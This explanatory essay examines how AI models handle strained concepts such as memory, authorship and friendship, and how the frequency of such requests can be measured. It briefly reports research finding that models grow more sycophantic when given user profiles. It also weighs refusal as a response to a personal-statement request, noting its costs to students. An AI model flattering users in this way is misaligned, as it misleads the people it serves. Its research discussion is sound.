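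### "Forget what I told you about my ex"

Someone who says "forget I said that" to another person can't be asking for deletion, because nobody can delete a memory on request. She is asking the listener not to mention it and not to let it affect how he treats her. An assistant's provider can do more, so the friend's request has at least five readings:

| Reading | What it would require | What could remain |
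|---|---|---|
| Don't mention him | An instruction that later chats follow | Every note and chat about him |
| Don't use what I said | Keeping those details, and conclusions drawn from them, out of the model's input | The stored text |
| Delete it | Deleting the notes, the profile entries, the chats and any connected source | Logs and backup copies |
| Delete every copy | Clearing logs, backups and copies held for review | Anything a trained model has learned from the chats |
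| Remove it from the model | Retraining without her chats, or changing the model to remove their influence | Possibly traces that nobody can detect |

The first reading requires the assistant to remember something. To follow "don't bring up Stan again", one of OpenAI's examples, it has to keep enough information to recognize Stan. OpenAI says its "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references without deleting the source. Under the second reading, the assistant must also stop using its knowledge that she lives alone to suggest single portions.

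Deleting a fact is harder than it sounds because it may be stored in several places, and many users would probably stop after deleting the chat. In ChatGPT, a separate saved memory can survive that deletion. Anthropic states that deleting a conversation no longer removes the memories Claude made from it, although it did under the older system. If the friend switches ChatGPT's memory off but keeps her chats, ChatGPT may create new memories from them when she switches memory on again. Google tells Gemini users who want to remove information that came from a connected app to both delete the chats and disconnect the app.

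Users have little control over the remaining copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026). Google disconnects these chats from her account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a detailed story about a marriage might still identify the couple.

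The fifth reading applies only if the provider trained a model on her chats, which OpenAI may do with personal accounts unless the user turns that setting off. Training slightly adjusts millions or billions of numbers, so no single number stores the information about her husband. Retraining from scratch without the chats would remove their influence but would be extremely expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting one example requires retraining only one model. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model directly, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of the chats' influence.

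Much of this is ordinary ambiguity, and the assistant can ask which reading she wants. But "forget" does meet the test for strain in the following case. Suppose the system also inferred from her late-night messages that she is careful with money and prefers quiet weekends, and stored both in her profile. Two people could agree on what the system has stored and where it came from, but disagree about whether the assistant has forgotten what she told it. One could say it hasn't, because it still uses conclusions from those messages. The other could say that these are facts about her and not about her ex. This question didn't arise with human listeners, because nobody could remove a conversation from a listener's memory and leave the impression it had made.

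### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

A court can also stop a provider from deleting users' chats. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order covered free and paid personal accounts, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions.

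OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the two sides agreed that, as of 26 September, OpenAI no longer had a general duty to preserve newly deleted data, and Wang approved the agreement. OpenAI resumed its usual deletions but had to keep what it had already set aside. The two sides then disputed which chats the publishers could examine. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

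If a user deleted a chat in June 2025, ChatGPT had forgotten it under the first two readings, because OpenAI kept the copy for the lawsuit and not to answer her questions. Under the third reading, ChatGPT had not forgotten it. The publishers had a legitimate need for evidence, and a company that can delete everything on request could also delete proof of its own wrongdoing. But users had deleted their chats on the understanding that OpenAI would erase them, and most had no say in the case.

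### Otto's notebook

The friend might say that the assistant keeps *her* memory, and some philosophers could take that almost literally. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the head. They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook and writes down what he needs to know. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

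Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, since he uses his notebook the way she uses her memory. If a process in his head worked the same way, we would call it part of his thinking, and they see no reason why its location should matter.

Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he consults it constantly, can get the information easily, and accepts what he reads without further checking. They didn't mean that every reference book is part of its reader's mind. They also noted that each entry is there because Otto once endorsed it, but they were less sure that a belief requires this.

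A heavy user may rely on an assistant as constantly as Otto relies on his notebook. Anthropic lists everything Claude remembers, organized by topic, so a user can read it as Otto reads his pages, but ChatGPT's summary gives only a high-level view.

Trust is harder to assess, because the user often reads only the model's answer, not the stored entry the model drew on. If she asks which restaurant she liked in Lisbon and accepts the reply, the memory works roughly like Otto's notebook. But when the assistant expresses sympathy while giving her a recipe, because of a note she has never seen, the memory is more like a file that somebody else keeps on her.

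Assistant memory has the most trouble meeting the condition that the person endorsed each entry in the past. Otto wrote his own entries, while roughly 95% of the assistant memories in the two studies were saved without a request. If "Otto likes Nirvana" had appeared in his notebook overnight, the notebook would be much less clearly a part of him. Clark and Chalmers could reply that people also pick up beliefs without noticing, and that this condition may be unnecessary. But the entry about Nirvana is a guess about the user's tastes, and it may be wrong.

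The company can also change the whole notebook. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system in 2026, it told those who thought Claude had forgotten something that they could export their old memory until 9 September and paste the missing part back in. Losing information doesn't by itself show that it was never part of someone's mind, since a stroke could destroy Inga's memory of the address. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a better objection in *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and the Extended Mind* (2004). Other people can reach and tamper with external records, so a sensible person stays on guard when she uses them, which she doesn't do when she recalls her own address.

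Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole idea in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), arguing that something doesn't become part of a mind by being connected to it, however closely. On their view, Otto has a poor memory, and his notebook and the friend's database are useful tools rather than parts of their minds.

Clark (2025) returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, where he argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. He compares fears about AI to Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. As a hopeful sign, he cites research suggesting that human Go players made more original moves after a program had beaten the best of them. He also thinks people need to become much better at judging when to trust what an AI system tells them.

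That advice is sensible, but it conflicts with one of Clark's conditions from 1998. The more carefully a user checks what her assistant remembers, the less she resembles Otto, who simply believes his notebook. Clark could answer that people also learn when to doubt their own memories, such as a half-remembered name at a party, and that those memories are still theirs. This reply works for facts that she looks up and recognizes, but not for a profile that influences the answers she gets without her seeing it.

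If any of an assistant's memory is part of a user's mind, changing that memory is more serious than updating software. Clark and Chalmers pointed out that, on their view, interfering with a person's surroundings can sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person.

### Other people in a user's memory

The friend's husband is in her assistant's memory too, and he never agreed to that. This happens in ordinary use. Anthropic advertises that Claude will know who a user's manager is and how she likes updates written. Google offers insights about "people in your world", and its *Make the switch* describes importing memories from another assistant, including a sibling's name. A user can thus move facts about someone else from one company to another without anyone telling that person.

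She has every right to her own account of her marriage, just as a diary belongs to its writer rather than to the people it describes. But as with a recorded meeting, a provider holds this account, and it can reappear in answers for years. Her husband can't read it or add his side. If she called him controlling while describing an argument one night, the memory may keep this as a fact about him. Anthropic's default excludes sensitive topics "like your health" and beliefs, but its documentation doesn't make clear how this applies to another person's health or beliefs.

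European data protection law gives people rights over data about them, even if they have no account with the company that holds it. The husband could therefore ask a provider to erase what it holds on him, if he had reason to think it held anything. The provider would then have to weigh his request against hers to keep her own history. If the memory is part of her mind, he is asking a company to edit her recollection of her marriage, but if it is the company's file on him, he is making an ordinary privacy request. Both descriptions fit the same text, so it is hard to say whose memory it is, and the answer has practical consequences.

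An assistant can usually help her without keeping his name or diagnosis. A note that she is going through a separation would be enough for it to avoid recommending a couples' cookery class.

### Which self to serve

Memory is useful because it changes an assistant's answers. In one OpenAI example, a user planning a trip to Singapore gets an itinerary for someone who likes wildlife photography and dislikes crowded bars. In OpenAI's example of a failure, an assistant with an outdated memory recommends takeaway food in Singapore to a user who has already gone home.

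Memory can also make an assistant too agreeable. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. Overly affirmative answers increased most when models had a profile of the user, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small and the effect varied between models, but the results suggest that an assistant with more information about a user may challenge her less.

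It is also unclear which version of the user an assistant should agree with. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personalized adviser that helps people live by their own values. It models both the user as she is and the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. But the user's picture of that person may be incomplete, contradictory or romanticized, and it changes over time. Lang calls the choice this creates the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she values now.

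Suppose the friend typed in January, "If I ever want to go back to him, remind me of tonight." In July she asks for help with a message inviting him to dinner. An anchored assistant would remind her of that night, and one that followed her current wishes would write the message. She may be lonely and about to do something she will regret, or he may have changed and she may have good reasons to forgive him. The assistant can't tell which from its stored notes. Dash and colleagues found that most entries about users' states of mind recorded wishes or goals, so the notes mainly show what she wanted when the assistant made them.

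Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user. It would point out that her request conflicts with what she said before, ask what has changed, and leave the decision to her. This is better than either fixed policy, since asking is often the only way to tell a lapse from a change of mind. But Lang thinks such an adviser would need to be competent in every area of philosophy, which is a lot to expect of an assistant helping with a text message. The user might also find the question intrusive.

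This also requires the assistant to have kept January's message. If the friend asked the assistant in June to forget what she had told it about her ex, and it really did, it will help her write the invitation without knowing there was anything to ask. Anna, who got up at two in the morning that January, will probably remember.

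## What assistants do when a request turns on a strained concept

An assistant that no longer has January's message can't ask about it. But some requests visibly contain a strained concept, and the assistant has to deal with it, even if only by picking a meaning and starting to write.

Suppose a seventeen-year-old who hopes to study nursing asks an assistant, "Write my personal statement for university." She has worked Saturdays in a care home for a year. Admissions staff read the statement to learn what she has done, why she wants the course, and how she thinks and writes. When applicants wrote their own statements, the page was evidence of all three. An assistant that knows about the care home can write a page from her facts, plausible guesses at her reasons, and its own sentences. She and her form tutor could agree on how the page was written and still disagree about whether it is a personal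 statement, and her university place may depend on whether it counts as one.

The assistant has six main options:

| Response | What the assistant does | Cost to the applicant | Cost to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the concept silently | Writes a finished statement | She may break the university's rules without knowing that she had a choice | Admissions staff credit her with reasons she never had |
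| Ask her | Asks whether the sentences have to be her own | Some time, and she may not know | Little, if she answers honestly |
| Offer versions | Supplies a full draft, an outline and some questions for her to answer | More to read, and the full draft is the easiest to take | The same as for a silent draft, if she takes that one |
| State the assumption and go on | Writes the draft and adds that it assumes the university allows this | Little, if she reads the note | Little, if she acts on it |
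| Apply the developer's default | Follows its maker's policy, such as commenting on drafts but not writing them | The policy may not match her university's | One company decides what "personal" means for all its users |
| Refuse | Declines to help with the statement | She loses help that the university may allow | Applicants without a parent or tutor to help them fall further behind |

Asking the user seems the safest option, but much depends on what the assistant asks. The user can't decide alone whether the sentences must be her own, because the university will rely on the answer. If the university has published a rule, the assistant can help most by telling her to look it up.

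The assistant also needs some facts it doesn't have, whatever "personal" means. If it asks what she remembers of her first shift, she might type three paragraphs about a man who wouldn't eat until somebody sat down with him. She would then have written much of the statement herself, so the question of whose words they are would matter less.

Refusing does little to protect the admissions staff, since the user can open another assistant in a minute. When not much depends on what the concept means, it is often fine for the assistant to choose an interpretation without saying so, since hardly anyone wants to answer three questions to get a birthday message.

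### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what can go wrong when a model silently chooses one reading of a term. Ambiguity collapse occurs when the term has several legitimate readings and the model produces just one, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people usually settle such terms. The definition covers vague words like "tall" as well as contested ones like "privacy", so it is broader than strain. It excludes words with only one sensible meaning in context.

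People and institutions also pick one reading all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. A model is cheap and always available, so any tendency in its answers affects a huge number of questions. People are perhaps more likely to accept a model's polished paragraph as final than another person's answer, which they may treat as something to think about. Finally, courts and medical bodies follow a known procedure, give reasons under somebody's name and can be challenged, which is rarely true of a model's answer.

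The difference in scale is hard to dispute, but the lack of procedure matters more in some settings than in others. In one insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". ChatGPT's answer was an unqualified yes, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Judges ordinarily compare definitions and defend their choice in public, and asking a model can bypass that procedure. The applicant had no such procedure to bypass, since she would otherwise have asked her form tutor or nobody.

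The paper sorts the risks into three levels. At the level of process, people lose the chance to work something out for themselves. Before rankings dominated the choice of American law schools, applicants gradually worked out what they wanted from a legal education by reading about schools and visiting them. Rankings let them skip that. An applicant who never has to say why she wants to be a nurse may lose something similar. Power over what the term means also moves from people who have to answer for their interpretations to the companies that design models.

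The assistant's answer is narrower or more slanted than it looks. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which a law prohibited. A yes or no about the Bible hides that it is a borderline case. A manager who asks which candidate is most "qualified" may mistake an answer based on the model's own criteria for an objective assessment.

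The many separate choices models make about what a term means together change the vocabulary that people share. Other meanings may fall out of use if most models choose the same one, and people may misunderstand each other if models choose different meanings for different users. Some words are also useful because they have no precise definition. The slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people angry about debt, housing and wages, and defining it precisely might have driven some of them away.

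The paper gives examples of these possible failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also concede that models must often choose a single reading to be useful. They count the choice as a problem only when it leads to one of the harms they describe, so most of what an assistant does with a word like "short" is not a problem by their standard.

They trace ambiguity collapse to several causes. Training tends to reward one confident answer and penalize hedging. Businesses that use models to moderate posts or rank job applicants want a label or a winner. A chat window encourages people to ask once and accept the reply. Prompts also leave out many details, so a model asked to draw "a woman in a kitchen" has to fill in her age, race and clothes from patterns in its training data.

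Developers could address these causes by training models to recognize several readings and list them or ask about them. An interface could show the readings side by side, or let users switch between a best guess and the alternatives. In one scheme for moderating content, a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who write the policy, which suits strained concepts well because it involves a person when readings disagree. An applicant at home has no policy team, so side-by-side readings would be more practical for her.

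### Rules that developers write

A developer can also decide some questions in advance. Under Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model critiques its own answers using written principles. The principles have to cover any request, so they are worded in general terms, such as "harmful" or the "most worthwhile" response, and the model has to decide what those terms mean.

Gur-Arieh et al. cite a test in which He et al. had a panel of separately trained models apply Anthropic's rules to the same scenarios. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. He et al. regarded the disagreement as inconsistency and proposed tighter rules, or tighter limits on how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh et al. think it reflects reasonable moral disagreement. Unanimous agreement would worry them more, because it would make one reading look like the only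 one.

Tighter rules can be useful, as the Harvard committee's tests for death were. But the committee's members signed their report, and courts and legislatures then decided whether to adopt it, while a company can put its own rule into effect without waiting for others.

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System-level instructions come next, followed by those of businesses that build products on the model, those of users, and finally guidelines. If a university offered applicants an assistant and told it to comment on drafts but not write them, an applicant shouldn't be able to get it to write one. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to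 follow users and businesses except in specific categories that require refusal or a safer answer.

OpenAI has dealt with companionship mainly by regulating how its models behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025. It discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. The section doesn't settle whether an assistant can be a friend, but a user who types "Just be my friend tonight" can't switch it off, and the model has to judge how much warmth is too much. OpenAI's rules for teenagers go further, and since December 2025 models should refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play with them and make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care.

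The rules for agents, from September 2025, compare the assistant to a consultant working for a client. It may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement about actions, subgoals and costs, and it should keep irreversible actions to a minimum and disclose them. Because agreement can be implicit, the manager's overnight assistant still has to judge whether it may invite her cousin for two weeks. The rule about irreversible actions helps more, because a promise of the spare room is awkward to take back and the assistant could instead say that she will reply in the morning. The comparison doesn't help with impersonation, since consultants normally sign their own names.

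In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A model that follows both would tell a user that it can't remind her on Friday, and wouldn't act as if "You said yesterday" were true if it had no record of that conversation.

OpenAI revised the whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the Spec now has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision added guidance on memory and personalization, explained how the model should use judgement in unfamiliar situations, and dropped most of the detailed style rules.

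The applicant, like the daughter with the eulogy, may have no view on whether the sentences should be her own, so faithfulness to her intent doesn't settle the question. "Human agency" doesn't settle it either, because an assistant could respect her agency by doing what she asks or by leaving the writing to her. OpenAI doesn't mention authorship in its announcements of these changes, though universities, journals and courts already have their own rules about it.

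OpenAI's rules on companionship and agents mostly tell a model what to do without settling what the disputed word means. Principles as broad as "most worthwhile" require the model to interpret the word before it can act. OpenAI's approach is easier to check, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. These tests can show whether a model behaves as OpenAI intends, but not whether OpenAI chose the right behavior.

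### Do models ask?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that the researchers think help people stay in control of their own decisions. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 good and varied ones. Another model, o3, scored every reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

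One set of messages left out crucial information. A model did well if it asked for what was missing, and lost four points if its questions left out the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. Four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. A Claude model from October 2024 also reached 66.9%, but its score dropped when almost anything was added to the message, such as a word limit, which applicants nearly always have.

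The newest models in the test date from August 2025, and OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now. A model could also be excellent at asking for missing facts without ever noticing a difficulty with the concept "personal". Asking more questions isn't always better. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer a good guess to a delay.

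Another set of messages tested whether models respect unusual values. A user might, for example, care a great deal about palindromes and have to choose between them and more money. Models scored well if they helped her act on her stated value rather than steering her towards the money. The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models scored 56.2% and Anthropic's 25.1%, although Anthropic's did best across the six behaviours. The researchers chose odd values to avoid setting off safety rules, so it isn't clear how the results carry over to common ones. For instance, an applicant might want to keep a clumsy sentence because it is hers, while the assistant keeps smoothing it out.

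Scoring the benchmark requires a judgment about whether an assistant should be a user's friend. In the set on social boundaries, a model loses points for agreeing to a personal or professional relationship that the user proposes. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. Someone who thinks an assistant can be a good companion might not see the lower score as a decline, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people would judge a purpose-built companion differently.

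As a check on the marking, 468 people also assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), o3 scored 0.58 against the people's average, while individual participants scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. The model's marks were therefore reasonably typical, but people disagreed a lot about what a supportive reply looks like.

### Can models analyse a concept?

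An assistant would first have to see where the concept "personal" is hard to apply before it could ask a useful question about it. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested a related skill on 20 concepts, including friend, consent and lying. Each concept started with a simple definition, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model looked for a counterexample to the definition, another revised the definition to fix the problem, and they repeated the process.

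The early rounds could go well. One model challenged the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" with the example of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. All five human judges accepted the example, since poker is still a game. But when models from three companies took turns for 50 rounds, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but their accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. Later repairs tended to add special cases rather than find a better idea, and showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help.

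Claude Opus 4.5 produced those ratings. It accepted 60% of a sample of 60 counterexamples from early rounds, while the human judges (the two researchers and three philosophy students) accepted 32% on average. The human judges also often disagreed with one another. Four of the five denied that make-believe without rules is a game, while Opus judged that it clearly is one.

Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play under the same conditions, so the results can't show whether philosophers would do better in 50 quick rounds. A strained concept may also have no stable definition. An assistant needs something more modest, such as one clear case that shows the applicant why the wording matters. When Opus played against itself, it judged 69% of its first counterexamples valid. Its judging was generous, but the result suggests it could often find such a case.

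An assistant would also have to tell a good objection from a bad one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts about subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts rated each one for how central its target was, how well it succeeded, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was, and gave it an overall mark.

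The researchers then had models rate the critiques and checked how often a model ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, counting large mistakes more heavily. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to rating critiques.

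The scores may overstate the models' ability. One researcher rated nearly all the critiques, and the long ones the team wrote were almost always strong, so a model could score well partly by recognizing the team's style.

One argument in the collection is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique almost no credit, because the premise only reports what she believes. The better objection is that anyone who calls all her beliefs true has already accepted her moral views. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 out of 1, apparently because the word "ought" appeared in the premise. An assistant that reacted to the phrase "personal statement" in the same way might lecture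 an applicant who had only asked it to check her commas.

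## How to measure how often requests involve contested concepts

Anyone measuring how often requests involve contested concepts first has to choose a unit, a population and a threshold. For example, one applicant may ask an assistant to check the commas in her personal statement, while another asks it to write the whole statement. Only the second request raises the question of what "personal" means. Contested concepts will look common if the count includes both requests, and rare if the count is stricter.

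### Units and populations

Suppose a user sends an assistant 40 messages in a week, spread over ten conversations, and only one message, "Just be my friend tonight", involves a contested concept. The rate is then 2.5% of messages, 10% of conversations and 100% of users.

The unit of counting matters just as much in real data. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) looked for requests for fiction in 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They found such requests in 34% of conversations, but in only 7.1% when they counted one conversation per user, because 2% of the users who requested fiction produced over 80% of the fiction conversations.

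A developer deciding what to train a model on might want the share of conversations that involve contested concepts. Someone who wants to know how many people ever encounter them needs the share of users over a stated period, because that share can only grow over time. Repeat users also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. In one group of WildChat conversations, about three-quarters of them from repeat users, *RAW* (2026) found that accounting for repeat users made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, more than six times as large.

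User populations also differ. Anthropic (2026) reports separately on Claude.ai, which consumers use, and on its programming interface, which mostly serves businesses. Anthropic counts sessions for its coding agent and found that about 56% consist of writing, fixing or testing code, while 13% produce analysis or prose. Presumably, few people ask a coding agent for a eulogy, but an agent that acts through its user's accounts can still raise questions about authority.

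### Contact, dependence and disagreement

A request is in contact with a concept when it falls in the area where the concept applies. Every request for help with writing is in contact with "author", even one about commas. Contact is fairly easy to detect because it depends mostly on the request's topic, but a great many requests that are in contact with a concept cause no difficulty.

A request depends on a concept if applying the concept differently would change what counts as a good response. "Write my personal statement" depends on "personal", because if the sentences have to be the applicant's own, the assistant should interview her, and if they don't, it can write a draft. "Promise you'll remind me on Friday" uses the concept of a promise but usually doesn't depend on it, because the user mainly needs the reminder.

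A stricter threshold also requires that informed people disagree about how the concept applies. A student's request for a finished essay depends on the concept of "own work" but doesn't meet this threshold, because there is little disagreement about whose work the essay is. Even this threshold includes some concepts that assistants haven't strained, since people may have disagreed about a concept long before assistants existed.

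To estimate how many requests depend on any of these concepts, multiply the share of requests in contact with each concept by the fraction of those that depend on it. Then add up the results and remove the overlaps. The figures here are invented:

| Concept | Requests in contact | Fraction of those that depend on it | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Memory | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
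| Friend | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The last column adds up to 3.5%, but it counts some requests twice. For example, "Write to Anna as I would, from what you remember about us" could depend on both authorship and memory. If 0.4% of all requests depend on two of the concepts and none depend on all three, then 3.1% depend on at least one. If informed people disagree about the concept in 30% of those requests, just under 1% of all requests meet the strictest threshold. Someone who counted contact could report up to 26% from the same data.

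Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, made a similar calculation for value tension, which is a different problem from a contested concept. They had a model classify 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. It found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 contained a value tension, or 25% of advice requests and 0.23% of all messages. The 25% is uncertain because there were so few cases, and their interval runs from about 17% to 35%.

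### Classifier errors when cases are rare

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of requests, so they usually have a language model classify them. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other requests that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the true rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 98%. In 10,000 requests:

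- 100 are real cases, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and it wrongly flags 2% of them, which is 198.
- It flags 288 requests altogether, and so reports a rate of 2.88%.

The reported rate is nearly three times the true rate, and over two-thirds of the flagged requests are false alarms, even though the classifier labels 98% of all requests correctly.

False alarms matter more as cases become rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They point out that if the true rate is 0.1%, a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable content will produce about as many false alarms as real hits.

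A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the reported rate, which is made up of real cases and false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models:

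true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 / 0.88, which is 1%, the true rate. Corrections can be large in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a related method on 2,977 British police logs, which lowered its estimate of the share containing signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%.

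The correction needs good estimates of the classifier's errors. Suppose researchers estimate specificity from 300 hand-checked requests that are not real cases. Chance alone could easily make their estimate 1.6 percentage points too high (99.6%) or too low (96.4%). The formula would turn the reported 2.88% into 2.8% with the high estimate and into an impossible negative rate with the low one. With 10,000 hand-checked requests, the corrected rate would usually fall between about 0.7% and 1.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity together barely exceed 1, which means the classifier is hardly better than guessing.

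The hand-checked requests also have to resemble the ones under study, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested automated judges of agents that carry out transactions, argues that a reported rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some cases.

### When raters disagree

The correction assumes that each request has a right answer, which usually comes from human raters. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh scored 0.90 when they judged whether conversations contained requests for fiction. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports only 0.25 for two people judging whether an assistant had completed a user's task.

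Researchers often respond to low agreement between readers by tightening the instructions or taking a majority vote. With a contested concept, either step can remove the disagreement they want to measure. If five of nine careful readers say that an applicant's statement is her own work and four say it isn't, a majority vote records it as her own work and leaves no trace of the split.

But raters get tired and misread things, so a low score doesn't prove that a concept is contested. Giving raters some of the same requests again two weeks later can help detect carelessness. If they contradict themselves on 10% of the repeats and each other on 30% of requests, inconsistency accounts for roughly a third of the disagreement. Some of that third may be real hesitation, because a person who is torn may answer differently on different days. Raters therefore need the option to say they can't decide.

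Raters should also give reasons, which can show what they disagree about. "She supplied the experiences" and "She didn't write the sentences" use different criteria for authorship, while "It's well written" suggests that the rater was answering another question. Giving reasons doesn't make people agree, though. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked for a written explanation each time someone rated the logic of a piece of advice, and agreement between people was still only about 0.10 on a weighted version of kappa.

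Finally, researchers can ask raters about the facts before asking whether the word "author" fits. Raters would say who composed the sentences, who will read them and what rules apply. If two raters answer these questions differently, they may disagree only about the facts. Researchers can then supply the missing fact and ask again about the word.

The classifier's correct answer can then be a fact about the panel, such as whether at least a third of its members reject the majority's view or can't decide. It can predict that people will disagree about whose statement something is even if nobody can say who is right.

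### WildChat and Anthropic Insights

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. Anyone can read the conversations, so researchers can check a classifier's labels and show real requests to a panel.

WildChat's users aren't typical, though. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later, larger release with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat had too many highly proficient heavy users, and many of its later prompts followed identical templates, as if a program had sent them. By the end of the periods they studied, people wanted the assistant to generate text in 55.3% of WildChat conversations and 11.6% of Copilot conversations. A WildChat-based estimate of how often requests involve the concept "author" could therefore be several times too high for Copilot. WildChat also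 required no account, so it probably contains few requests that rely on an assistant's memory of earlier conversations.

Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, lets researchers study more typical use without reading the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, a model answers set questions about each conversation, and software groups similar answers together. The system then describes each group, discards groups that are too small, and shows researchers only the descriptions and totals. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

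That figure is less encouraging for contested concepts than it looks. Tamkin and colleagues say that the tool isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the tool was tested on topics, not on judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings. Deciding whether a request depends on the word "friend" is more like making one of those judgements than identifying a topic.

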